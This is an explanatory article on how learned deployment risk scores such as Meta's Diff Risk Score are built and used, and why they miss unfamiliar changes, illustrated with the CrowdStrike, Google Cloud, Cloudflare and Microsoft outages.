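# Why learned deployment risk scores miss unfamiliar changes

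## How a deployment risk score is learned and used

A deployment risk score estimates how likely a software change is to cause an outage once it goes live. A model computes the score after training on records of earlier changes, most of which caused no problems, though a few broke something. Meta scores every change to its code and uses the scores to decide which changes need extra scrutiny and which can go ahead with little or none. Amazon's Prime Video has tested a similar system, and an open-source version exists for smaller teams.

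A "change" here means one unit of code or configuration that an engineer, or increasingly an AI agent, submits for release. Engineers also call it a diff, a commit or a pull request. An "incident" is an outage or other serious fault in the live system. The research field behind the scores is called just-in-time defect prediction, because the prediction comes when a change is submitted. The idea goes back to 2000, when Audris Mockus and David Weiss published a method in the *Bell Labs Technical Journal* for predicting the risk of software changes. Mockus later helped build Meta's system, the Diff Risk Score, the running example here.

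### One change, from submission to release

Suppose an engineer at Meta edits three files in a service that handles logins. She uploads the edit to the company's review tool with a title and a test plan, which lists the checks she ran. Automated tests run, colleagues comment, and she revises. Once they accept the change, it "lands", meaning it joins the single shared codebase from which Meta builds its products. It then reaches the live system through a staged rollout, in which a small part of the system gets the change first and the rest follows while engineers watch the logs, ready to undo it.

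The score is used just before a change lands. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, describe a model that scores each change in near real time and a gate that blocks changes scoring above a threshold. Meta first used these gates at sensitive times such as holidays and weekends, where they replaced the code freeze, the old practice of stopping nearly all changes for a while.

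If the login edit scores above the gate, the system blocks it and shows the engineer an explanation. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one such screen, in which the engineer is told that the test plan is too short at two characters, advised to find a second reviewer, and warned that files in the change have caused incidents before. The engineer can improve the change, wait until the gate lifts, or give a reason for landing it anyway, which may need a manager's approval.

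### Labelling past changes

To learn from past changes, a model needs their outcomes. Meta gets these from its incident reviews, which must record what triggered each incident (Meta calls an incident a SEV, for "site event"). Some triggers are not software, such as hardware failures, dropped network links and traffic surges. When the trigger is a change, the review names it. Several changes can combine to cause one incident, and one change can cause several incidents. A change named in a review gets the label 1, and every other change gets 0.

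Most researchers have worse data than this. They start from a bug fix and use a heuristic to guess which earlier change to the same files introduced the bug. Mockus and colleagues warn that these guesses may be extremely inaccurate. Prime Video used Meta's approach. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) started with 377 post-incident reports for incidents attributed to a change. They used a language model to extract references to specific changes, and experts checked the links. After filtering for confident matches, they had 149 risky changes and 2,831 others.

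A label of 0 means only that no review traced an incident to the change. The change may still be faulty because, as Kurup and colleagues point out, not every faulty change leads to a report.

### Features

A model of the traditional kind cannot take in "an edit to the login service". It needs measurements, and each measured property of a change is a feature. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, list the features that Meta's production model used at the time:

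| Group | Features |
| --- | --- |
| Size | Lines added and deleted, relative to the size of the file; whether the change creates new files; whether it does nothing else |
| Spread | Number of files in the change; number of authors who have modified those files |
| Criticality | Whether a file in the change had an earlier incident; whether its folder had one; whether a file is part of a highly critical service |
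| File | Total logical complexity of the files; programming language |
| Author's record | Whether the author created the file; number of changes the author has landed before |

Meta's team calculated almost 100 candidate features and kept about a dozen, partly because many were near-duplicates. For example, at the level of single files, a standard measure of branching in the code had a correlation of 0.96 with file length, so dropping one of the two lost almost no information. The team also wanted features that would make sense to an engineer whose change had just been gated.

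In a closely related version that Mockus and colleagues fitted, the strongest feature by far was whether any file in the change had an earlier incident. It contributed 488 to the model's fit, measured on a statistical scale called deviance. Membership of the core codebase contributed 91, the volume of code involved contributed 80, and no other feature contributed more than 30.

Some of the learned associations look backwards. For example, more reviewers and better test coverage went with higher risk. Mockus and colleagues attribute this to engineers sensing which parts of the system are fragile and sending more reviewers and tests there, while the model has no measure of what the engineers sense. The weights record what went together in past data, which need not be what causes incidents. A change that touches only recently created files also gets a lower score. The rationale is that little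 of the system is likely to use such code straight away.

### From features to a number

The production model in the 2024 study was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The x's are the features and the b's are the weights. Training finds weights that give high values of p to changes labelled 1 and low values to changes labelled 0. Raising a feature by 1 multiplies the odds of an incident by e raised to the power of that feature's weight. If the login edit starts with odds of 1 to 999 and the weight on "earlier incident in a file" is 1.1 (both numbers are invented), an earlier incident in one of the three files roughly triples the odds, since e^1.1 is about 3, and p rises from 0.1 to about 0.3 per cent.

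None of this involves reading the code. A change that only adds comments can't cause an outage, yet it may get a high score because it touches a file with a bad history. Abreu and colleagues therefore tried language models, which take a change's title, test plan, file names and edited lines as text. Their best model, iDiffLlama-13B, is based on CodeLlama, a publicly available model for code. The team trained it further on Meta's code and past changes, then fine-tuned it to predict the 0 or 1 at the end of each labelled change. A new change's score is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to 0 and 1.

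The model turns the text of a change into a representation, a long list of numbers, from which it computes the score. *DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025), the open-source counterpart of Meta's system, uses the model's internal numbers at the last piece of the input as a summary of the whole change. A small final layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers and squeezes it to between 0 and 1, much as a logistic regression does with its features. However, nobody chose these numbers by hand or can readily say what each one measures.

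The hand-picked features were still useful. Abreu and colleagues also fed the language model's score into the logistic regression as one more feature, alongside the author's record and the history of the files.

### From a number to a decision

Someone still has to choose the threshold. At Meta, a team first decides what share of changes it can accept holding back, say 20 per cent. It runs the model over three to six months of past changes, finds the score that 20 per cent of them exceed, and enters that score into the gating tool. The share actually held back may differ, since new changes may score higher or lower as a group than the old ones did.

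The 2024 study used a 5 per cent gate on weekends, when few engineers are available to fix problems, and a 10 per cent gate in periods of intermediate concern. It used a 50 per cent gate at times like Black Friday, when usage is high and an outage does the most harm.

Meta now also expresses thresholds by counting up from the lowest-risk changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) uses P5 to mean that only the 5 per cent of changes with the lowest scores qualify for some lighter treatment, and P50 to mean that the lower half qualifies. A P50 threshold and a 50 per cent gate divide the ranking at the same point.

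### What the 2024 test measured

Abreu and colleagues trained their models on 855,282 changes from January 2022 to early May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. They tested on 181,052 later changes, from July to the start of October 2023, with 305 incidents. All of these changes came from one organisation within Meta, though the best model did about as well on a second organisation. They ranked the test changes by each model's score and counted how many incidents fell above each gate. The table gives the percentages, with a random gate for comparison.

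| Model | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 5.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Logistic regression | 18.7 | 27.9 | 84.6 |
| StarBERT (an older type of language model) | 11.5 | 23.6 | 68.9 |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned | 23.6 | 35.7 | 83.0 |
| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 26.2 | 42.3 | 88.5 |

The smaller of the two fine-tuned Llama models performed best, which Abreu and colleagues attribute to its extra training on past changes. Without fine-tuning on incident labels, the same model did worse than the plain regression at every gate. These differences are imprecise because there were only 305 incidents, so sampling error alone is about five or six percentage points either side of the 42.3% result.

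These percentages are the model's **recall** at each gate: of the changes that caused incidents, the share that scored above the threshold. A recall of 42.3 per cent means about 129 of the 305. It does not mean 129 incidents prevented. The test replayed history, and a change that waits out a weekend may land unaltered on Monday and cause its incident then. (For weekend gates that is largely the point, because on Monday there are people to deal with it.)

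The **base rate** is the share of all changes that cause an incident. In the test period it was 0.17 per cent, or about one change in 600. Because so few changes cause incidents, the scores also have low **precision**, which is the share of flagged changes that cause incidents. The 10 per cent gate holds back about 18,100 changes to catch those 129, so its precision is 0.7 per cent, and roughly 139 of every 140 changes it stops are harmless. That is four times better than picking at random, but an engineer whose change is stopped would still be right to think it is probably fine.

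Models tested elsewhere can have far higher precision without being any better, because precision depends on how common bad changes are. Sayedsalehi and colleagues report 49 per cent precision at 84 per cent recall on a public dataset from 14 Apache projects, in which about 26 per cent of changes introduced a bug of some kind. A hypothetical gate of similar quality might catch 84 per cent of bad changes and wrongly stop 20 per cent of good ones. Its precision would be 51 per cent if one change in five were bad, but 0.7 per cent at Meta's base rate.

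Prime Video's results are higher again, with precision of 93 per cent and recall of 79 per cent at a base rate of 5 per cent. The base rate explains only part of this. Kurup and colleagues had only 149 risky changes, which they had selected for clear links to incidents. They also used cross-validation, repeatedly training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest without regard to date. This is an easier test than Meta's, where every test change came after the training period.

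**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks changes, independently of any gate. It is the chance that a randomly chosen incident-causing change scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DRS-OSS reaches 0.895 on the Apache data. Abreu and colleagues give no AUROC, but their three gates allow a rough estimate. Almost all changes are harmless, so the share of all changes above a gate is close to the share of harmless ones, and each gate marks a point on the curve. The area under straight lines joining these points is about 0.70 for the logistic regression and 0.76 for the best language model. Even with an AUROC of 0.76, the language model's precision is below 1 per cent.

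### Whether the number is a probability

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of incidents, so about a fifth of the changes scored 0.2 should go on to cause incidents. A model can rank changes well without being calibrated. If a calibrated model's scores were all halved, the order of the changes and the AUROC would stay the same, but the scores would be half the observed frequencies.

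Because of how Meta trains its models, their raw scores are not true probabilities. Fewer than one in 400 training changes caused an incident, so a model could do well by labelling every change harmless. To prevent this, Abreu and colleagues resampled the training data to contain five harmless changes for every harmful one. If a model were perfectly calibrated on the resampled data, a raw score of 0.5 would correspond to a real risk of about 1.1 per cent.

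The effect is well known outside software. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) explains that models trained after many common cases are removed generally overestimate the probability of the rare one. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the effect on calibration in five public datasets, none of them about software, using expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates. Discarding common cases until the classes were equal in size raised this error from 0.052 to 0.186, but AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.839, so someone checking AUROC alone would hardly notice the problem.

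Just-in-time defect predictors can also be poorly calibrated. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (Shahini, Bartel and Pohl, 2025) reports average calibration errors for three predictors on two open-source projects, ranging from 3 per cent for a simple logistic regression to 35 per cent for a neural network called DeepJIT. A standard correction is Platt scaling, which fits a small logistic regression from raw scores to outcomes on data that the model did not train on. It helped the worst models a lot and the simple regression very little.

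A gate that holds back a fixed share of changes uses only the ranking of their scores, so calibration hardly matters. Calibration becomes important when somebody reads a score of 0.02 as "a 2 per cent chance of an outage", or weighs that risk against the harm a delay would do.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The first large uses were selective freezes. Before Meta had a model, its experts listed the risky parts of the codebase. In a replay of past data, blocking changes to those parts would have stopped 27.3 per cent of all changes and caught 38 per cent of incidents. A regression that stopped the same number of changes would have caught 60.8 per cent. During the winter freeze of 2023, the regression held back 16 per cent of changes. Compared with the previous winter, 42 per cent more changes landed and incidents fell by 52 per cent. Mockus and colleagues credit the model, but the comparison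 cannot separate its effect from other differences between the two winters.

By August 2025, Meta counted 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing which tests to run, picking reviewers and judging the risk of a release. During one partner event in 2024, engineers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked. Meta had also begun building models for configuration changes, which it described as another large source of incidents. It said this work was at an earlier stage.

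The version that Liu and colleagues describe in July 2026 uses a larger model, Llama3-70B, and still outputs a single 0 or 1. They added highlighting, which marks the parts of a change that carried the most weight inside the model. In 54 per cent of a set of changes that had caused real outages, the top two highlighted blocks included a line that experts blamed. Those two blocks covered about a quarter of the changed lines.

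The more consequential shift is that the low end of the ranking now matters. Adams and colleagues report that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51 per cent in a year, with AI agents accounting for more than 80 per cent of the increase, and that reviewers were not keeping up. The company now uses low scores as one of several conditions for approving changes automatically. The default threshold is P5 for changes by human authors. It is generally P20 for AI-written changes, and P50 for families of AI-written changes with a clean record.

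## What makes a change unfamiliar

Meta's thresholds, including the P5 mark for automatic approval, come from old changes. They hold for new changes only if those changes resemble the old ones in the ways that determine whether something breaks.

### How the distribution can shift

Write X for the features of a change and Y for its outcome, 1 for an incident and 0 for none. The training distribution, P_train(X, Y), gives the probability of each combination of features and outcome among the changes from which the model learned. P_now(X, Y) does the same for the changes it scores today. A distribution shift is any difference between the two:

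P_now(X, Y) ≠ P_train(X, Y)

To find out what kind of difference it is, one can split the joint probability in either of two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) is the mix of changes. P(Y = 1 | X) is the chance of an incident given a change's features, which a risk score is meant to estimate. P(Y = 1) is the base rate of incidents, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of features among harmful changes and among harmless ones.

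| Kind of shift | What differs | What stays the same | Software example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input shift (also covariate shift) | The mix of changes | The risk of a change with given features | Large edits become more common, but each is as safe as before |
| Base-rate shift (also label shift) | The share of changes that cause incidents | What harmful and harmless changes look like | A company raises its bar for declaring an incident, and half of the old kind of incident no longer counts |
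| Concept shift (also concept drift) | The risk of a change with given features | Often the mix of changes | A settings file that one minor tool used becomes a file that every server loads at start-up |

Input shift can raise the base rate without making a model's scores wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of changes are small, with a risk of 0.1 per cent, and 10 per cent are large, with a risk of 0.8 per cent. The base rate is then 0.17 per cent, as in Meta's 2023 test period. If large changes grow to 30 per cent of the total, the base rate rises to 0.31 per cent, but the risks for small and large changes stay the same, so a model that had estimated both correctly would still be correct. Its scores would become unreliable only if the mix moved towards changes with few or no examples in its training data.

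The mix of changes at Meta is shifting quickly. Going by the company's growth figures, AI agents make more than a quarter of all changes. This is a pure input shift if an agent's edit is exactly as risky as a person's edit with the same features. Otherwise, the relation between features and outcomes has shifted too.

Base-rate shift is the easiest of the three to correct. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of every change by the same factor:

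new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate ÷ odds at the old base rate)

When the base rate falls from 0.17 to 0.085 per cent, the correction factor is about one half. The ranking of changes stays the same, so a gate that holds back a fixed share of them still holds back the same ones. Meta deliberately shifted the base rate when it resampled its training data, and the same formula corrects for that shift.

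Concept shift is harder, because the old data is now misleading about changes that look normal. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the causes for health checks, the rules that compare live measurements with limits while a change rolls out. A well-tuned check stops fitting when the service's workload changes, the service acquires new dependencies, or a library it relies on starts to emit a new class of error. The paper doesn't cover risk scores, but they are estimates about the same services, so they probably go out of date for the same reasons.

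Real shifts are usually mixtures, and it can be hard to tell from outside what has shifted. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages at large organisations between 12 and 17 November 2026. According to press reports, Wall Street executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress that the outages were related to fixing security vulnerabilities. A wave of patches would be an input shift, and if engineers were also rushing them out, there would be a concept shift too. However, Hochstein found explicit reports of patching for only one of the nine, the NSA's own outage.

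### Rare, unusual and risky changes

A change is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if the training distribution contained no changes of its kind. This depends on how changes are sorted into kinds, and there is no standard way to do that. The first edit in a new programming language, for example, could count as a new kind of change or as just another small edit. For predicting incidents, it is sensible to treat two changes as the same kind if they can go wrong in the same ways.

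A rare change is of a kind that occurs in the training distribution, but seldom. In practice, the line between rare and unfamiliar changes is blurry because a model learns from a finite sample. Meta trained its 2024 models on 855,282 changes, so a kind that makes up one change in 100,000 would appear eight or nine times. At that period's incident rate, there is only about a one in fifty chance that any of these caused an incident, so the data would contain examples of the kind but almost no information about its risk. A kind that makes up one change in a million would have only a 57 per cent chance of appearing in the sample at all.

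An outlier is a change whose measurements lie far from most others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a study of image classifiers, that such an input may come from a sparse part of the training distribution, even if the distribution hasn't shifted. Suppose a company runs a tool every quarter that renames something across 6,000 files. The change is far larger than an edit to the login service, but the model was trained on plenty of examples of it. An unfamiliar change, by contrast, can be average in every measurement.

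Unfamiliarity is also distinct from risk, and alone it doesn't indicate whether a change will cause an outage. The company's first change to a new format for internal documentation is unfamiliar but almost certainly safe, while an edit to a fragile payment file that has caused five incidents is risky even though it is familiar. A change is unfamiliar when the record of past outcomes, the score's only evidence, has little bearing on it.

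### New architectures and new failure modes

Suppose the login team moves its session records, which show who is logged in, from one central database to a cache spread over many machines. The changes that build the cache create new files, call new libraries and set options that no earlier change touched. The architecture is new, but it may still fail in familiar ways, since a mistyped address would break either system in much the same way.

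A new failure mode can also appear in an architecture that hasn't changed in years. For example, a routine edit to an old login service might make it fail in a way that no earlier change had caused, perhaps because two time limits that had never mattered now interact.

A repair can put a building into a state that its control logic does not handle, even when the building's design has not changed. In October 2026, a cable fault cut one of the two power feeds to a Google data centre in the UK. The breaker on the other feed was open for repairs, but the sensors were on the far side of that breaker and still measured a live voltage, so the control logic did not start the generators. No software release caused this outage. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the failure unfolded in an order unlike earlier outages of its kind, and that the company was looking for extra signals so that its replicated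 storage could detect such a sequence.

Image-recognition researchers have names for a similar division, but the names fit risk scores badly. Li and colleagues use "covariate shift" for differences that don't change the label, such as the difference between photographs and cartoons of cats. They use "semantic shift" for new classes, as when someone shows an airplane to a model that can answer only "cat" or "dog". Risk scores use only two labels, so a new kind of outage still gets a 1, the same as the hundredth outage from a mistyped address. A new failure mode is therefore never a new class. If it appears in the data at all, it appears as concept shift, meaning that certain ordinary-looking features start to occur with label 1 more often than they used to.

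A new architecture may change whether an edit should be labeled harmless. A login edit that was harmless may stop being so when the team rewrites it for a distributed cache, whereas a picture of a cat keeps the label "cat" even when it is drawn as a cartoon.

### Visible and invisible novelty

A model receives only a change's features, φ(c), where c is the change together with everything that influences its effects, including the state of the live system. If c is of a new kind, it has **visible novelty** when φ(c) falls where the training data has few or no points, and **invisible novelty** when φ(c) falls among the features of ordinary past changes.

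Invisible novelty is possible because the feature map φ discards information. Suppose two versions of the login edit have the same author and change 40 lines in the same three files, but one rewords some error messages while the other switches the service to the distributed cache. The two versions can have identical values for a dozen features like those in Meta's 2024 regression. Any model that uses only those features would then give both versions the same score, whatever weights it has learned and however much more data of the same sort it is trained on.

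A language model that takes the edited lines as input receives the difference between the two versions. It may still represent them similarly, because training on incident labels favours distinctions that helped to predict past incidents. Some of what is new about a change may also not be in its text. KL and colleagues write that a "non-trivial residue" of defects shows up only under the load, data and dependencies of the live system. Meta runs changes in a test tier that imitates live traffic, but its engineers find the scale, the mix of hardware and the load on other services difficult to reproduce there. Google Cloud had an outage of this kind in February 2026, when a configuration change to a safety filter for its Gemini models caused nearly two hours of errors. The change opened code paths that caused trouble only for specific requests, so its effect depended on what customers sent.

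Whether a change looks unfamiliar depends on both the change and the features used to describe it. Adding one well-chosen measurement can reveal novelty that the existing features miss.

The choice of features even affects which kind of shift one finds. Suppose changes with some particular set of features x have always carried a risk r_old. A new kind of change arrives with exactly the same features and a risk r_new, and makes up a share q of the changes at x. The risk at x is now

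P(Y = 1 | x) = (1 − q) · r_old + q · r_new

If r_old is 0.1 per cent, r_new is 5 per cent and q is 2 per cent (invented numbers again), the risk at x is 0.198 per cent. Judging by the features alone, the risk at x has nearly doubled, which is concept shift. Someone with the full descriptions can see that every old kind of change is as safe as before and that a new kind, fifty times riskier, has appeared, which is input shift. Both accounts are correct, but only the full descriptions can be used to identify the changes that need attention.

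### Near and far

Researchers also sort unfamiliar inputs by how far they are from the training data. A near out-of-distribution input resembles that data in some way, and a far one is less similar. For the login team, a switch from one common database library to another would be near, while a first change written in a hardware description language would be far.

How unfamiliar an input is to a model depends on how far it is from the training data in the model's own features. Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had not learned the details that separate cats from dogs, because it didn't need them to tell cats from vehicles, so its features placed the dogs among the cats. A standard measure of distance from the training images separated the dogs from images of the trained classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely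 better than guessing. An input that looks very different to a person can also be close to the training data in the model's features. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane happens to have the features the classifier uses to tell them apart.

A far input's novelty is plain in its features, and the nearer an input is, the less visible its novelty becomes. To check how much is visible, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labeled feature vectors from both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody has examples of next year's unfamiliar inputs. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder sets of images, so some of the novelty was invisible in those features, at least to a linear rule.

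A change can resemble past changes by every available measure and still take down millions of machines, because similarity doesn't show how much damage a change can do.

The changes in the following outages are test cases for the definitions. Nobody has reported that a learned risk score rated any of them, so any remark about how their features would have looked is an inference from the companies' own accounts.

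### CrowdStrike, July 2024: one new value

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. Between software releases, it sends out small files of detection rules, which are configuration data and contain no new code. In February 2024 it introduced a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the code that fed data to the rules supplied only 20 values.

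According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed the missing value because every test case and every early rule of this type had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the software did not need to read the value. CrowdStrike released one such rule on 5 March and three more between 8 and 24 April, and all of them worked as expected, according to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*.

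On 19 July the company released two more, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21. Computers that received it tried to read a twenty-first value, which was past the end of the list, and crashed. KL and colleagues put the number of crashed computers at 8.5 million.

By most general measures, the July rules were simply the fifth and sixth in a series with a clean record, with the same type, the same file and the same sort of content. CrowdStrike's staff judged by resemblance too. The trade magazine Intelligent Tech Channels gives the reasons for releasing the rules: the tests before the first deployment, trust in the program that validates such files, and the earlier successful releases. (The validator had a fault of its own. It checked the rules on the assumption that 21 values would arrive.)

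The change differed from earlier ones in only one value of one field, so it was close to inputs the model had already seen. Features for size, authorship and file history would not have shown that it was new. A count of earlier rules with a specific pattern in field 21 would have set it apart, because that count was zero. A language model would have had the new pattern in its input, but it could not have learned from the record of past rules that field 21 was special.

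Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar experience on 5 December 2025. Its engineers used a killswitch to turn off a set of test rules in its firewall. They had used this tool several times before, and they followed the written procedure. But they had never used it on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs a further set of rules. Cloudflare (2025) found that this combination triggered a bug that had been in the code for many years. For about 25 minutes, the bug affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of the company's web traffic. Here too, the informative count is the number of earlier uses of this tool on this type of rule, which was zero.

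First uses are common, which makes it hard for a risk model to use them as a warning sign. If a typical change contains 200 values and pairings that one could count, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being a first use, then 87 per cent of changes contain at least one. Field 21 stands out only in hindsight. In CrowdStrike's case, comparing the 21 fields in the definition with the 20 values in the code would have caught the error. This check requires no learning from past changes, and the company added it to its build tools eight days after the outage.

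### Google Cloud, June 2025: old data, new code

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 came from two changes made two weeks apart. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report in full.

The system at fault, Service Control, checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May Google added a feature to it for extra quota checks. The new code could not handle missing data, but it ran only when a certain kind of policy was present. Google rolled out the feature region by region, and the faulty code never ran during the rollout because no such policy existed at the time.

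On 12 June someone inserted a policy change with unintended blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, ran the new code for the first time and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

Google doesn't describe earlier policy changes, so we can't say exactly how similar this one was to them, but it was an entry in a table that exists to hold such policies. Its blank fields can be measured. If earlier entries were always complete, a model that receives the entry's contents could detect that the blanks are new, while a model that receives only the change's size, its author and the table's history could not.

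The blank fields were only part of the cause. The code that crashed did not exist before 29 May, so the same entry could not have crashed it a month earlier. In the notation above, x is the same on both dates, but P(Y = 1 | x) is different. This is a clear case of concept shift, and it was caused by an earlier change, possibly by another team, that had been released without a fault.

The number of times the new code had run in the live system, which was zero, would have revealed the danger. That number is not a property of either change. It was not informative when engineers submitted the code on or before 29 May, because it is zero for all new code at that stage. By 12 June it was informative, but only to someone who knew that the policy entry would trigger that code.

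### Cloudflare, November 2025: a harmless-looking cause and a glaring effect

Cloudflare's larger outage, on 18 November 2025, involved both kinds of novelty at different points in the same chain of events. Cloudflare (2025) published the details the same day.

Cloudflare runs a machine-learning model that estimates whether a website visitor is a person or a bot. A configuration file lists the roughly 60 traits the model uses. Cloudflare also calls these traits features, but they measure web traffic, not deployment risk. A database query generates a new copy of the file every five minutes, and the copy goes out to the whole network.

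At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed database permissions as part of a project to improve security and reliability. The change gave users explicit access to a set of underlying tables that they could already access implicitly, so those tables now appeared in lists of the database's contents. The query behind the bot file retrieved such a list without specifying a database, so it began to return extra copies of each trait. The file grew to more than 200 entries, and the software that handles traffic, which had reserved memory for only 200, stopped with an error.

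The permissions change looks unremarkable as an input to a risk score. Cloudflare does not say how many similar changes it had made before, but this one was part of continuing work, it went out to the database gradually, and it granted access that users in effect already had. It was dangerous because a query in another system was written on the assumption that the list would cover only one database. One can check for this dependency by searching the company's code for queries that read the list without naming a database, but that requires knowing which assumption to look for. No feature computed from the permissions change alone would capture the dependency.

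The bot file is the opposite case. Cloudflare had been generating a new copy every five minutes, or 288 a day, and says the file's size had previously been fixed. A file with more than 200 entries instead of about 60 is clearly a far input, and one line of code that counted the entries would have caught it. But a program generated the file and no engineer submitted it as a change, so a gate on submitted changes would not have scored it. Cloudflare has since said that it will check the files it generates as strictly as files that come from its users.

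The failure was also unfamiliar to the people dealing with it. At first, only some parts of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing. Internal errors rarely behave like that, and the team initially suspected an attack.

### Microsoft, November 2026: three months without trouble

In the outages described so far, something new reached the live system shortly before it failed. But when Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around the world on 12 November 2026, Microsoft traced the fault to a software change that had begun rolling out in July (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*). The change had run worldwide for more than three months without causing problems. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers in a key network gateway had stopped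 responding.

Microsoft (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in Windows, specific to a configuration that its email service uses, and to three conditions that coincided. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email service's gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers even this combination within normal operating limits. Its test labs missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines, and the problem was worse on newer machines with more processing cores.

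The published details don't allow a comparison between the July change and earlier ones. But its features could not have included the maintenance schedule, the rerouting of Teams or the number of people at work in North America on a Thursday four months later. One relevant property did exist in July: the labs had not tested the change on the larger machines under realistic traffic. Meta's published list of features includes nothing that measures what testers left out. If a model had been trained by Meta's method in October, its training data would have included the July change as a harmless example, with the label 0.

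## How a model scores a change it has never seen

A risk model returns a number for every change, including one unlike anything in its training data. The usual models have no output that means "no basis for an estimate". The number is always based on past changes, though logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks use them in different ways.

### Logistic regression

Take a small logistic regression with invented coefficients:

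log-odds = −6.5 + 0.5 ln(files) + 1.2 (earlier incident in a file) + 0.7 (critical service) − 0.1 ln(author's past changes + 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the incident and critical-service terms are 1 if true and 0 if not. The log-odds are z in the earlier formula, so the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

An engineer with 1,000 past changes rewords an error message in one file of the login service. The service is critical, and the file has no recorded incidents. Since ln(1) is 0 and ln(1,001) is about 6.9, the log-odds are −6.5 + 0.7 − 0.69 = −6.49, which gives a score of 0.15 per cent. The score would have been the same if she had instead edited one line of that file to switch on a code path that had never run in the live system, because every feature would have had the same value.

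| Change (same author throughout) | Files | Earlier incident | Critical service | Log-odds | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewords an error message | 1 | 0 | 1 | −6.49 | 0.15% |
| Switches on an untested code path | 1 | 0 | 1 | −6.49 | 0.15% |
| Adds a comment to a file with an earlier incident | 1 | 1 | 1 | −5.29 | 0.50% |
| Creates the distributed session cache | 12 | 0 | 0 | −5.95 | 0.26% |

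The comment can't break anything, yet it scores more than three times as high as the untested code. The last row is the login team's new architecture, which adds twelve files for a service that nobody has tagged as critical yet because it is so new. It scores about half as high as the comment.

Logistic regression scores by resemblance in a literal sense, which becomes clear from how it learns. Training can start with every coefficient at 0 and improve them in small steps. At each step, the algorithm takes the feature values of every past change, multiplies them by the model's current error on that change (the label minus the predicted probability), and adds a small fraction of the result to the coefficients. When training ends, the coefficients are therefore a weighted sum of the past changes. Write f₁ to f_N for the lists of feature values of the N past changes, each with a constant 1 for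 the intercept, and f for the new change's list. Then:

b = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + α_N f_N

z = b · f = α₁(f₁ · f) + α₂(f₂ · f) + … + α_N(f_N · f)

Each α is the accumulated error on one past change. It is positive if the change caused an incident, because the label is then 1 and the prediction is always lower, and negative if the change was harmless. The product f₁ · f measures how much two changes overlap by multiplying their values feature by feature and adding the results. Past incidents therefore raise a new change's log-odds and harmless changes lower them, each in proportion to its overlap with the new change. Switching on the untested code path alters none of the overlaps, so the log-odds stay the same.

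The formula also limits what a newly added feature can do. Suppose CrowdStrike had scored its detection rules with such a model, and someone had added the feature "has a specific pattern in field 21" before July 2024. The feature would have been 0 for every earlier rule, so its coefficient would have stayed at 0. The feature would have shown that the rule that crashed 8.5 million computers differed from earlier rules, but it would not have changed that rule's score.

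### When no history looks like a clean history

In the example, "earlier incident in a file" is 0 both for a file that engineers have changed 2,000 times without an outage and for a file created this morning. If each of those 2,000 changes had carried the 2023 average risk of 0.17 per cent, the chance of no incident would have been only about 3 per cent, so the old file is probably safer than most. There is no such evidence about the new file, but the model treats the 0 the same way for both.

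A model can have features that distinguish a new file from an old one with no incidents. Meta's 2024 regression has flags for changes that create new files, but the coefficients on those flags reflect past new files, most of which were used by only a small part of the system at first. The model would treat a new settings file that every server loads at start-up like any other new file. The flags also return to 0 at the file's second change, when its incident flag is the same as that of a file that has gone ten years without an incident.

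Other features can hide missing information in the same way. Meta's regression represents programming languages with seven yes-or-no indicators. A company's first change in an eighth language would have 0 for all seven, as would a change to any other kind of file without an indicator. The hardware description language given earlier as an example of a far input is therefore not far in these features.

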